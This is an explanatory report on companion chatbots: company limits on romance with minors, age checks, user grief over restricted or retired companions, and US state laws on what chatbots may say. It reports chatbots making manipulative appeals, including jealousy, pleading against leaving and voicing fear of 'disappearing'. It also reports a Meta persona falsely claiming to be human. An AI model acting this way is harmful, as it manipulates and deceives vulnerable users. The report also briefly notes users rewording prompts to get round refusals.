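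A classifier that reads one message at a time will also miss a romance that builds slowly. For self-harm and violence, OpenAI has begun to write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that later replies can take into account. These do not yet cover romance or dependence. OpenAI reported that its 2025 models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about self-harm, but it gave no such figure for emotional reliance. A correction applied inside the model as it runs, such as activation capping, might hold up better, since it doesn't depend on an instruction near the top of the text.

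### Memory, notifications and time limits

Some limits change the software around the model rather than the model's replies. A company can choose not to save notes about the relationship, so that jealousy in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. But this makes the companion forgetful, and forgetting was one of the main things Chen and Hiniker's participants quarrelled about with their companions.

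Notifications are easier to control than chat replies because ordinary code sends them. A Character.AI companion sent one woman a notification asking why she was with a person and not with it. The company could have prevented this by letting companions send only messages that users had scheduled, but users who like surprise good-morning messages from their romantic companions would no longer get them.

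OpenAI promised teenagers reminders to take breaks, but Common Sense Media's testers saw only two across nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions spread over several chats, so the software seems to count messages in one chat rather than time in the app. Parents can also set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down. This limit was much firmer, although a determined teenager could get round it through the device's settings.

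Such settings also depend on parents using them. When OpenAI announced the teen version, Common Sense Media warned that most families get no benefit from parental controls, because they don't understand them or never turn them on.

### Finding out who is a child

Every limit for minors relies on age assurance, which is any method of checking whether a user is an adult. The weakest method is to ask users their age. Hwb, the Welsh government's education service, warned in a guide that users could easily enter a false date of birth when Character.AI asked for one. The guide was written before Character.AI had finished closing its chats to minors.

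OpenAI also asks users their age, but it estimates age as well from how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and what they talk about. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), anyone whose age is unclear should get the teen version, and adults can then prove their age. They do this through an outside identity service, so adults mistaken for teens have to hand over personal documents to get the adult version.

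Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age estimate with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and told ChatGPT outright that they were 13. No account switched to the teen version. A week may be too short for software that looks at long-term habits. ChatGPT did repeat the user's stated age correctly in its replies, but the model that reads the conversation is separate from the software that sorts the accounts, and the stated age did not change how that software sorted them.

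A stricter age estimate would identify more children but also mistake more adults for children. There is a good case for accepting this for romantic chat, since an adult can correct the mistake in a few minutes, while a child mistaken for an adult has no reason to correct it.

### Closing the chat

Character.AI's first limit covered only sexual dialogue with minors. The company introduced changes to block it in October 2024, on the day Sewell Setzer's family sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The six replies show that a filter for sexual content does not block romantic replies.

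A year later, Character.AI went further and announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and later lowered the limit, Fortune (2025) reported. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would identify minors.

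Closing the chat is the only limit that stops all six replies, including slow build-ups and implied romance that a filter would miss. It also stops reply A. Teenagers who used the characters to write comedy or rehearse a difficult talk with a friend lost those uses as well as the boyfriend characters.

Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue trouble. The company may have lost paying users because of the closure, but nothing published so far shows that the closure caused the bankruptcy.

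Meta limited its chatbots for teenagers in stages. In August 2025 it said it would train its models not to flirt with minors and would keep minors away from user-made sexual characters, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) wrote that teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters, on subjects such as sport and hobbies, and that parents would be able to switch the characters off. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its characters worldwide while it built a new version, but still let them use its general assistant.

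### The rules for adults

For adult users, companies have mostly argued about sexual content. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. The company delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

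OpenAI gave milder reasons for shelving adult mode. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quoted a spokesperson who said that other work mattered more to more users, and that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults". OpenAI also wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date in September 2026. The rule against erotica still allows adults to set up an affectionate partner on ChatGPT, as three of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had done.

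Microsoft set the same limit. Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, said in October 2025 that the company would not build chatbots for simulated erotica. That rule would allow all six sample replies. Suleyman has also argued against building AI that seems conscious, an argument that would count against the reply "I missed you".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, focuses more on dependence. Under it, Claude can give emotional support, but should care whether the person has other support and be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Companies that build on Claude can give it a persona, but it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, a rule that Billie's answer to Bue would have broken.

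| Company | Main limit or choice | What tests and users report |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Works only if the age check does |
| Meta | Characters paused for teenagers; romance with adults still allowed in August 2025 | Personas courted adults in Reuters' 2025 tests |
| OpenAI | No romance or implied feelings for teenagers; no erotica for anyone | Explicit romance refused, friend-like replies common |
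| Anthropic | Support that doesn't displace other people; no denying it is an AI | Usually declined a human role in a 2025 benchmark, but set few boundaries with users in difficulty |
| Microsoft | No erotica | No test of possessive replies |
| Replika | The user chooses friend, partner, sibling or mentor | Reviewers describe advances after choosing sibling or mentor |
| xAI | A jealous persona, written by the company | Possessive replies still common in January 2026 tests |

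A chatbot with strict rules on romance can still get a poor safety rating. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rates Claude a moderate risk and both Grok and ChatGPT for Teens unacceptable, but these ratings concern young users and cover much more than romance.

Replika's setting should be the best limit for adults because it lets each person decide. It fails if a chatbot set to "sibling" still flirts, as the reviews suggest happens. To make the choice effective, Replika would have to test each setting separately and publish how often a chatbot set to "sibling" makes a romantic advance.

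The least protected users are adults whose chatbots start romantic exchanges without being asked. Neither the erotica rules nor the rules for teenagers cover them. The closest protection is OpenAI's aim that ChatGPT should not seek an emotional bond, but the company's published figures measure only how the model responds to people who are already attached, not how often it starts such exchanges.

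## What happens to users when a romantic companion is restricted?

Many people grieve when a company changes or withdraws a companion they love. The best-known cases are Replika's removal of erotic role play in 2023 and OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model in 2025. Limits on romantic replies cause real distress, but mainly to people who are already attached. The same limit should cause much less distress if a company sets it before users form relationships under looser rules.

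### Replika's change of February 2023

Replika's paid version unlocked romantic and erotic features, according to *Replika in the Metaverse* (2022). Subscribers could make the companion a partner or spouse, and the spouse setting invited them to "Exchange vows and roleplay married life". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the fullest account of the app update that followed, lists prices of $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

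On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. It gave the company 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In response, Replika strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role play in every country, including for adults who had paid for it. The authority later fined the company.

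Replika companions that used to return a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". Luka, Replika's parent company, had given no warning, and users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote of sexual rejection and heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original companion, including erotic role play.

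### Measuring the distress

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used language models to classify the mood of each post and a dictionary of phrases to find mentions of mental health problems.

| Measure | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
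| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points and stayed high for nearly a month. It did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the increase. The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad, and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion and 40 described losing the companion altogether.

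The posts are good evidence that the change to Replika upset users, but they can't show how many became ill. Four times as many posts appeared each day after the change, and upset users had more reason to write than contented ones. The 63 posts about mental health are alarming individually, but too few to give a rate of depression among Replika's users. The chatbot also lost a sexual feature and became colder at the same time, without explanation, so it's impossible to tell from the posts how much each of these contributed.

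In one experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Their expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100, compared with 8 among people told that nothing had changed. In another, 302 users imagined an improvement. Expected mourning averaged 21 if the companion understood them better and 40 if it could also love 600 other users at the same time, compared with 14 if nothing changed. People who felt that the companion was no longer the same one mourned it more and valued the app less. These are reactions to imagined updates, but they suggest that a company can cause grief without changing sexual content.

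*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory of why a restricted companion may no longer seem like the same one. After an update, users may give most weight to the features that make the companion who it is to them, such as shared history or the way it responds to them, rather than to how many features survive. A Replika that turns its user down could therefore seem like a stranger even if it keeps its name, face and memories. The theory concerns robots that live with people for years, and nobody has yet tested it directly.

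### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed users' access to GPT-4o, the model on which many people had built their companions. OpenAI meant this as an upgrade, not as a limit on romance. But one Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning" and asked for the earlier model back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and that many called the newer models "cold" or "soulless".

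OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Some still found their companions different, according to Futurism's *404 Boyfriends*. The restoration was temporary, and in early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end outside developers' access to the model through its API that February.

Users protested OpenAI's forced switch from GPT-4o for reasons besides grief. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users complained that OpenAI had broken working methods they had spent months refining. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,400 posts. Around 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*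 reports that the forced switch drove the protest more than attachment alone. Because both samples consist of protest posts, they can't show what share of all GPT-4o users minded the switch.

### How users keep a companion going

*Large Language Lovers* describes what attached users did next. Its researchers analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13 between October and December 2025. They received 502 survey responses but rejected most as spam or unreliable. The interviewees' relationships had lasted about ten months on average, and none had set out to start a romance.

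Few users gave up on their companion when a model changed. Many kept documents describing the companion's character and their history together so that they could restore both in a new chat. Some reworded their messages to avoid refusals, and others moved the companion to another company's model, which users call "porting". Several praised Grok for having fewer restrictions, although they often disliked its manner. If one company sets strict limits, its most attached users may therefore move to a less careful company.

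Some users liked the change. One said the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" on GPT-5, and others found the new model clearer. But about a third of the forum's discussion was about model changes or how to cope with them, and the forum's mood, which had been slowly improving, began to slowly worsen.

Three interviewees said that their companion had told them it was afraid of "disappearing". Such replies, which resemble sample reply F ("Please don't go"), often deepened the user's bond with the companion. They also make an ordinary software update seem like the death the companion said it feared. A company that expects to retire a model could spare users some of this distress by training it, well beforehand, to stop giving such replies.

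### Closures and the ban on teenagers

A companion can also disappear for reasons unrelated to romance. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or legal compliance was a reason for 15 of them, business circumstances for 11 and technical development for five. Eight of the 30 changes shut down a whole service. The company behind Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, closed after a funding round collapsed. A man called Mike, who lost his companion Anne when the app Soulmate closed in 2023, told a researcher "I hope she can come back," according to Scientific American.

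Do and colleagues had enough Reddit data to measure reactions to 19 of the changes. They ran classifiers on about 7.1 million posts and comments from the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% after a change, and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by 11.5%. If 2 posts in 100 had contained suicidal language before, about 2.2 would afterwards. The range of uncertainty for the suicidal language estimate includes no increase, and the classifier may also have counted some posts about a companion's "death" as posts about the user's own. Reactions were stronger when a change took away a way of relating to the companion, such as romance or access to a particular model.

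There is much less evidence on teenagers, although Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read roughly 800 Reddit posts on losing a companion. They call the ban "much-needed" but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Do and colleagues found no clearly stronger reaction to changes aimed at children and other vulnerable groups than to other changes, but they had too few such changes for a reliable comparison. Neither team followed individual teenagers, so it is unknown how many moved to another app, how many spent more time with friends, and how long the distress lasted.

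### Two opposite lessons

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companies should avoid changes that make a companion seem like someone else. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who drew almost the opposite lesson from GPT-4o, arguing that if a model can make people so attached that they campaign against its retirement, the attachment is itself a safety concern.

Users' grief over a restricted companion is a strong argument against abrupt changes, but a much weaker one against limits themselves. Someone who joined Replika after it restricted erotic roleplay in February 2023 had no erotic companion there to lose. People also mourned GPT-4o and Soulmate, which their companies withdrew for other reasons, so a company that allowed every kind of romance could still cause the same grief by withdrawing its chatbot.

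How much a restriction hurts users must also depend on what the company removes. In these cases users lost sexual role play, a familiar manner or the whole companion. None of the studies measured what happens when a company removes only the jealousy and pleading and keeps the affection. In the experiments with imagined updates, people mourned far less when the update made the companion more understanding than when it made the companion cold. The rewritten Mia, who asks after Sam instead of resenting him, seems closer to the more understanding companion, though a user who enjoyed her jealousy might disagree.

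People grieve for many things they don't depend on in any harmful way, so users' hurt doesn't by itself prove dependence. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. Replika scored 64 out of 100, well above a favourite brand at 47 but below a pet at 75, and few people would call love for a pet a disorder. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, notes that the evidence does not establish dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

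Reliance on a companion counts as emotional dependence only if it also harms the user or displaces other people, and grief alone is not evidence of either. One married father, quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, had role-played as a prince with a female knight who protected him. He deleted the app because he was spending more and more time in that world, and then felt empty and "broken". He might have felt just as empty after losing a harmless hobby, so the evidence of dependence in his case is the time and attention the app took from the rest of his life.

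Treating protest as proof of dependence also makes the claim impossible to refute, because calm acceptance is taken to show that the limit did no harm and objection to show that users needed it. A fairer test would be whether users eventually become less lonely and more sociable, as they should if the companion was displacing people, or stay lonelier, as they should if it was their main support. Zhao and colleagues found the first pattern when people gave up AI for two weeks, but the participants had volunteered and mostly used ChatGPT for tasks.

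The forum studies end too soon to settle this, since both accounts predict a bad first month. Do and colleagues estimated that loneliness rose more after changes that came without practical help, and that this extra rise faded at a rate that would erase it in about ten days. People may have recovered, but they might equally have left the forum or rebuilt the companion elsewhere, as many people in *Large Language Lovers* did.

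### Making the change less painful

Companies have rarely tried to make these changes easier for users. Only 10 of the 30 changes came with adequate notice, and only eight came with practical help such as chat exports, refunds or continued access to an old model. Companies did worst with the five changes that restricted what users could say or role-play, the kind of limit discussed here. None of the five came with adequate notice, and only one came with any help.

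Advance notice probably helps users, but it isn't enough by itself. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. The Reddit data showed no clear difference in immediate reactions between good and poor notice, but depressive language increased more over the following days when notice was poor. Soulmate's users had about a week's warning, and some still held digital funerals.

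A farewell might give people a clearer ending, but no major platform had designed one by early 2026. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more signs of closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves, which is a reason to let users choose when to say goodbye within a notice period. Their prototypes, which have not yet been tested with users, include a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan is clear from the start. Knox and colleagues suggest a happier model in the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet that could in some cases find a mate and leave instead of dying. A company would need to test any farewell scene carefully, because a model told to play a companion parting from someone it loves could easily produce reply F.

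Exporting chats and memories lets users keep a record of the relationship. In the Reddit data, the odds of lonely language rose 49% more after changes made without practical help than after changes made with it. But practical help ranged from refunds to farewells, so the effect of exports alone is unclear. Exports can also prolong the loss. One user repeatedly fed saved conversations and letters into a chatbot to revive a companion, watched her "glitch, and die again", and called the cycle an addiction. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it. An export should therefore come with a plain statement of whether the old companion is coming back.

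Letting existing adult users keep their old terms has the most direct evidence. In the experiment, the option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning from 51 to 39 among people who imagined a cold companion. That was still well above the 16 reported by people who had the same option but whose companion hadn't changed. This second group mourned more than people with an unchanged companion and no such option, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change. It therefore seems best to offer a way back only to users whose companion has changed.

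Replika's restoration followed this principle, but only after seven weeks of uncertainty. The company could have exempted existing adults from the start and applied the new rule to newcomers, provided its age checks were good enough to satisfy the regulator. An exemption makes sense for sexual role play or declarations of love that an adult has chosen. It makes much less sense for a companion that threatens suicide when its user tries to leave, because the exempted users would be the most likely to believe they had to stay.

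## What do laws forbid companion chatbots to say?

Several American states forbid companion chatbots from acting as a child's girlfriend or boyfriend, and the strictest also forbid them from claiming to have feelings. Adults get much less protection. Even the strictest laws let a company send all six sample replies once it has established that the user is an adult.

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. All 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Ten also require companies to protect minors, usually through "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that maximise use. The paper gives points and rewards as examples of such features, so an affection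 score like Ani's might count. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York and California have since passed stricter laws on children.

### Washington and Oregon

Washington's law, HB 2225, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the House passed, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), applies its rules for minors if a company knows that a user is under 18 or directs its chatbot at minors. The company must then take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", including "mimicking romantic partnership", encouraging children to keep things from their parents, and presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.

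The list also covers simulated "distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. Sample reply F, "Please don't go. I can't bear being without you," closely matches this description. But the item applies only if the user has first shown a wish to leave. A tired student had said nothing about leaving when ChatGPT told him it feared he would stop talking to it, so the same message to a child would fall outside this item. The message might still break the law, because the list only gives examples of manipulation.

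Oregon's law starts on the same day and has a similar rule: if a minor wants to end the conversation, the chatbot can't produce a message that "simulates emotional distress", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Companies must also take measures to stop chatbots from falsely claiming to be human or sentient, simulating emotional dependence, or engaging in romantic innuendo with minors. Neither state's rule on distress covers the teasing "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people chatting longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, though Washington's separate item on discouraging breaks might.

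Oregon's rules apply when a company has "reasons to believe" that a user is a minor, whereas Washington's apply only when it knows. The difference matters when a child mentions being 13 in a chat. Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT they were 13, and it never moved their accounts to the teen version. Such a message would surely give a company reason to believe that the user was a child, but it is less clear whether the company "knows" something that a user has told only its chatbot.

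People can sue under both laws. In Washington they can recover their actual losses, which a court may triple. In Oregon someone who has suffered an injury can recover at least $1,000 per violation, but the law doesn't define a violation. If a chatbot pleaded with a teenager once a week for a year not to leave the conversation, the minimum could be $1,000 for the whole course of conduct or $52,000 for 52 separate pleas. The larger figure would give a company a strong reason to test how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye.

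### California's two laws

California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. When a company knows a user is a minor, the law requires it to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists these duties. None of them concerns romance or jealousy, so a company can send a child all six sample replies and still comply with SB 243.

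The state's second law, SB 1119, regulates chatbots' replies much more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its rules on what a chatbot may say take effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". They must also prevent claims that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human".

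Another clause covers a chatbot's claims to understand the child because of "a special or unique relationship". This is the only rule in these laws that seems written for reply D, "Nobody understands you as I do." It would apply to a chatbot playing a best friend as well as one playing a boyfriend.

Unless a parent decides otherwise, SB 1119 also requires companies to switch off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations for children, and to limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. A child on these settings would not receive the notification in which a Character.AI companion asked a woman why she was with a person. A 16- or 17-year-old can still reopen an old chat, as long as the company doesn't use stored chats to build a lasting profile.

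SB 1119 may leave a gap in California's protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, and the amended section gives no later date for the deletion. Unless another provision delays it, neither law's rules for minors would apply between January and July 2027.

### New York's twelve features

New York's law, S9051B, is broader than any of these. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 and promised that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law bars twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". The table lists the six most relevant to companionship, with wording from New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) and invented examples in the last column.

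| What the law bars | Wording | A harmless reply that it might also cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of life or feeling | "human, alive, or experiences human emotions" | A human detective's line in a mystery game |
| Claims of a relationship | "personal relationship, professional relationship" | "I'm your maths tutor" |
| Opinions and appeals | "personal opinions or emotional appeals" | "I think your second draft is better" |
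| Flattery | "flattery or sycophancy" | "What a great question!" |
| Questions about feelings | "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" | "Are you nervous about the exam?" |
| Use of older personal information | "more than twelve hours previously" | "How did the exam go?" |

The other six cover deceiving minors about the chatbot's nature, encouraging secrecy or isolation, promoting suicide or drug abuse, sexual content, putting engagement above safety, and anything similar that the attorney general adds by regulation.

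The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. It bars the use of information about a user's mental health from any earlier session, with no exception for emergencies. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks about painkillers on Tuesday, a chatbot that follows the rule as written can't connect the two messages. OpenAI's "safety summaries" exist to make such connections. California avoided the problem by exempting information that a company needs to keep a child safe.

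New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, named "romantic partner" among the forbidden roles, banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me", and let injured users sue for punitive damages. Legislators removed all three provisions before Hochul signed the bill, but they made the rule on flattery stricter by banning it altogether. The January version had barred flattery only where a chatbot put it above the user's safety.

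Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (LaCasse, Levy, 2026) and *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions one news report that gave 1 June 2027, a date Bot Mutiny couldn't reconcile with the law's text. It also mentions an approval memo from the governor. In New York, such memos sometimes record amendments that legislators have agreed to pass later, so the date could still change, but for now companies have to plan for January.

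### Connecticut's test of what a chatbot can do

Most states ask companies to make a reasonable effort. Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut instead forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions.

If a well-trained chatbot breaks the rules in only one reply in 100,000 but sends minors a million replies a day, the company can foresee about ten forbidden replies every day. The company might still satisfy a law that requires reasonable measures. Under Connecticut's test, it would have trouble arguing that the chatbot was incapable of such replies, because a language model gives almost any sentence at least a tiny probability.

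A court might well read "capable of" less literally, but the safest course for a company is still to keep minors out altogether. California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which had much the same test, would have barred companions "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or engaging a child in sexual talk. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, worried that it could end up banning children's use of such chatbots entirely.

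### The six replies under four laws

The table applies four of the laws to a 15-year-old whose age the company knows. In Washington, Oregon and California, "barred" means that the company must take measures against the reply. New York's law is stricter and makes it unlawful to offer the feature. The answers are interpretations of the laws' wording, since no court has yet applied them to replies of this kind.

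| Sample reply | Washington | Oregon | California, from July 2027 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "That sounds like a hard day." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| B, "I missed you while you were away." | Unclear | Probably barred, as a claim to be sentient | Barred, as a claim of emotion | Barred, as a claim of emotion |
| C, "I love you." | Barred, as romance | Barred, as romance | Barred, as romance | Barred, as a relationship |
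| D, "Nobody understands you as I do." | Probably barred, as exclusive reliance | Unclear | Barred, as special understanding | Barred, as a relationship |
| E, "Why were you with Sam and not me?" | Probably barred, as isolation | Probably barred, as emotional dependence | Barred from a romantic partner, less clear from a friend | Barred, as an emotional appeal |
| F, "Please don't go. I can't bear being without you." | Barred, as distress at leaving | Barred, as distress at leaving | Barred, as a claim of emotion | Barred, as an emotional appeal |

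None of the four laws mentions jealousy, but Reply E would still be hard to send legally in New York. The company would break a second rule there if the chatbot remembered Sam from an earlier session. Reply A's legality is slightly doubtful in New York because someone could call it a personal opinion about the user's day. But it also responds directly to what the user wrote, and the rule on emotional content allows direct responses.

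For adults, the answer depends mainly on whether the company has checked their age.

| Law | Adult whose age the company has checked | Adult whose age it has not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A to F allowed | A to F allowed |
| Oregon | A to F allowed | A to F allowed, unless something suggests a minor |
| California, from July 2027 | A to F allowed | Same rules as for a child |
| New York | A to F allowed | Same rules as for a child |

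In California, a company must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. New York bars the twelve features until the company has checked the user's age, so a company there can't legally offer a companion that says "I love you" to an adult who refuses an age check, even if the adult asks for one.

### What protects adults

Washington has the most useful rule for adults who didn't choose a romance. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, "including when asked". Thongbue Wongbandue asked Meta's chatbot Billie several times whether it was real, and it assured him it was. The rule would have applied to those answers, but not to the flirting. He lived in New Jersey, which isn't among the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues list.

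Laws more commonly require reminders that the chatbot is not human. Washington requires one at the start of each interaction and every three hours, or every hour for minors. New York's older companion law, in force since November 2025, also covers adults but focuses on reminders and detecting suicidal thoughts (WSHU, 2025).

States can also use general consumer law, which doesn't depend on the user's age. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. A successful claim about adults could restrict companies in ways that the companion laws don't.

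In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they approve characters, make money from engagement and test for harm to children. Such orders can require companies to hand over internal test records, but the inquiry is a study and sets no rules.

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to minors and require them to verify every user's age. A year later, Levy wrote that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

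The European Union's AI Act covers adults too. It prohibits manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This ban might apply to a companion that threatens suicide whenever its user tries to leave, but is unlikely to apply to a plea that keeps someone in a chat for another 26 seconds. The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

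A regulator can evidently change a companion chatbot's replies without having any rule about them. Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika under privacy law, and its original order in 2023 led Luka, the company behind the app, to remove erotic role play worldwide. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million, mainly because Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no effective age checks. Neither failing concerns what Replika wrote to users.

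In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that addressed dependence more directly. The draft prohibited companies from making it a design goal to create dependence or replace social contact. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. It also required companion services to let users leave easily and not obstruct them. This last requirement would have covered reply F for adults as well as children. None of the four state laws does that once a company has checked the user's age.

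### Can a company tell what counts as flattery?

New York's law doesn't define flattery, sycophancy or an emotional appeal. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

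The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, made the same point in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of the bill. It argued that the ban on opinions would stop an AI tutor from writing "I think you did a great job on that answer." That complaint still applies because the signed law keeps the clause on opinions, though the memo's complaint about the word "I" no longer does.

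Supporters can answer that many laws use general words and leave regulators and courts to settle their meaning. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, and Colorado's attorney general proposed some for that state's law in August 2026. But from January a company faces a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Without regulations, it will have to guess what the law means, and it may find it cheapest to make its chatbot curt with every child.

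Other states have written narrower rules. California bars praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Under that wording, a chatbot could tell a 15-year-old that her essay opens well, but not that she is the most gifted writer it has ever met. The distress rules in Washington and Oregon are even clearer because they specify both the trigger and the forbidden response, so a tester can send a chatbot 500 goodbyes and count how often it breaks the rule.

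Washington's wording creates a different problem because it covers praise "designed to" foster attachment and outputs "designed to" promote isolation. Companies may reply that nobody designed the outputs to have those effects. That could be true, since a model can learn to write jealous replies from fiction. A rule about what a chatbot does in a given situation is easier to apply than one about the purpose behind it.

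### Do the laws cover ChatGPT?

New York's law applies to any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which describes both ChatGPT and Replika. The law exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they can't discuss anything else. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. Brinsa (2026) concludes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the law can cover general-purpose assistants. Bot Mutiny agrees that the definition is broad and the exemptions narrow, but notes that no regulation or ruling has settled whether the law covers these assistants.

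The Business Council objected that such a definition would include homework tutors, language-learning apps and shopping assistants, which don't pose the risks of a companion chatbot. It preferred the definition in New York's 2025 law, which covers systems built to simulate a lasting human relationship. It also complained that the bill had no exemption for education, and the signed law still has none.

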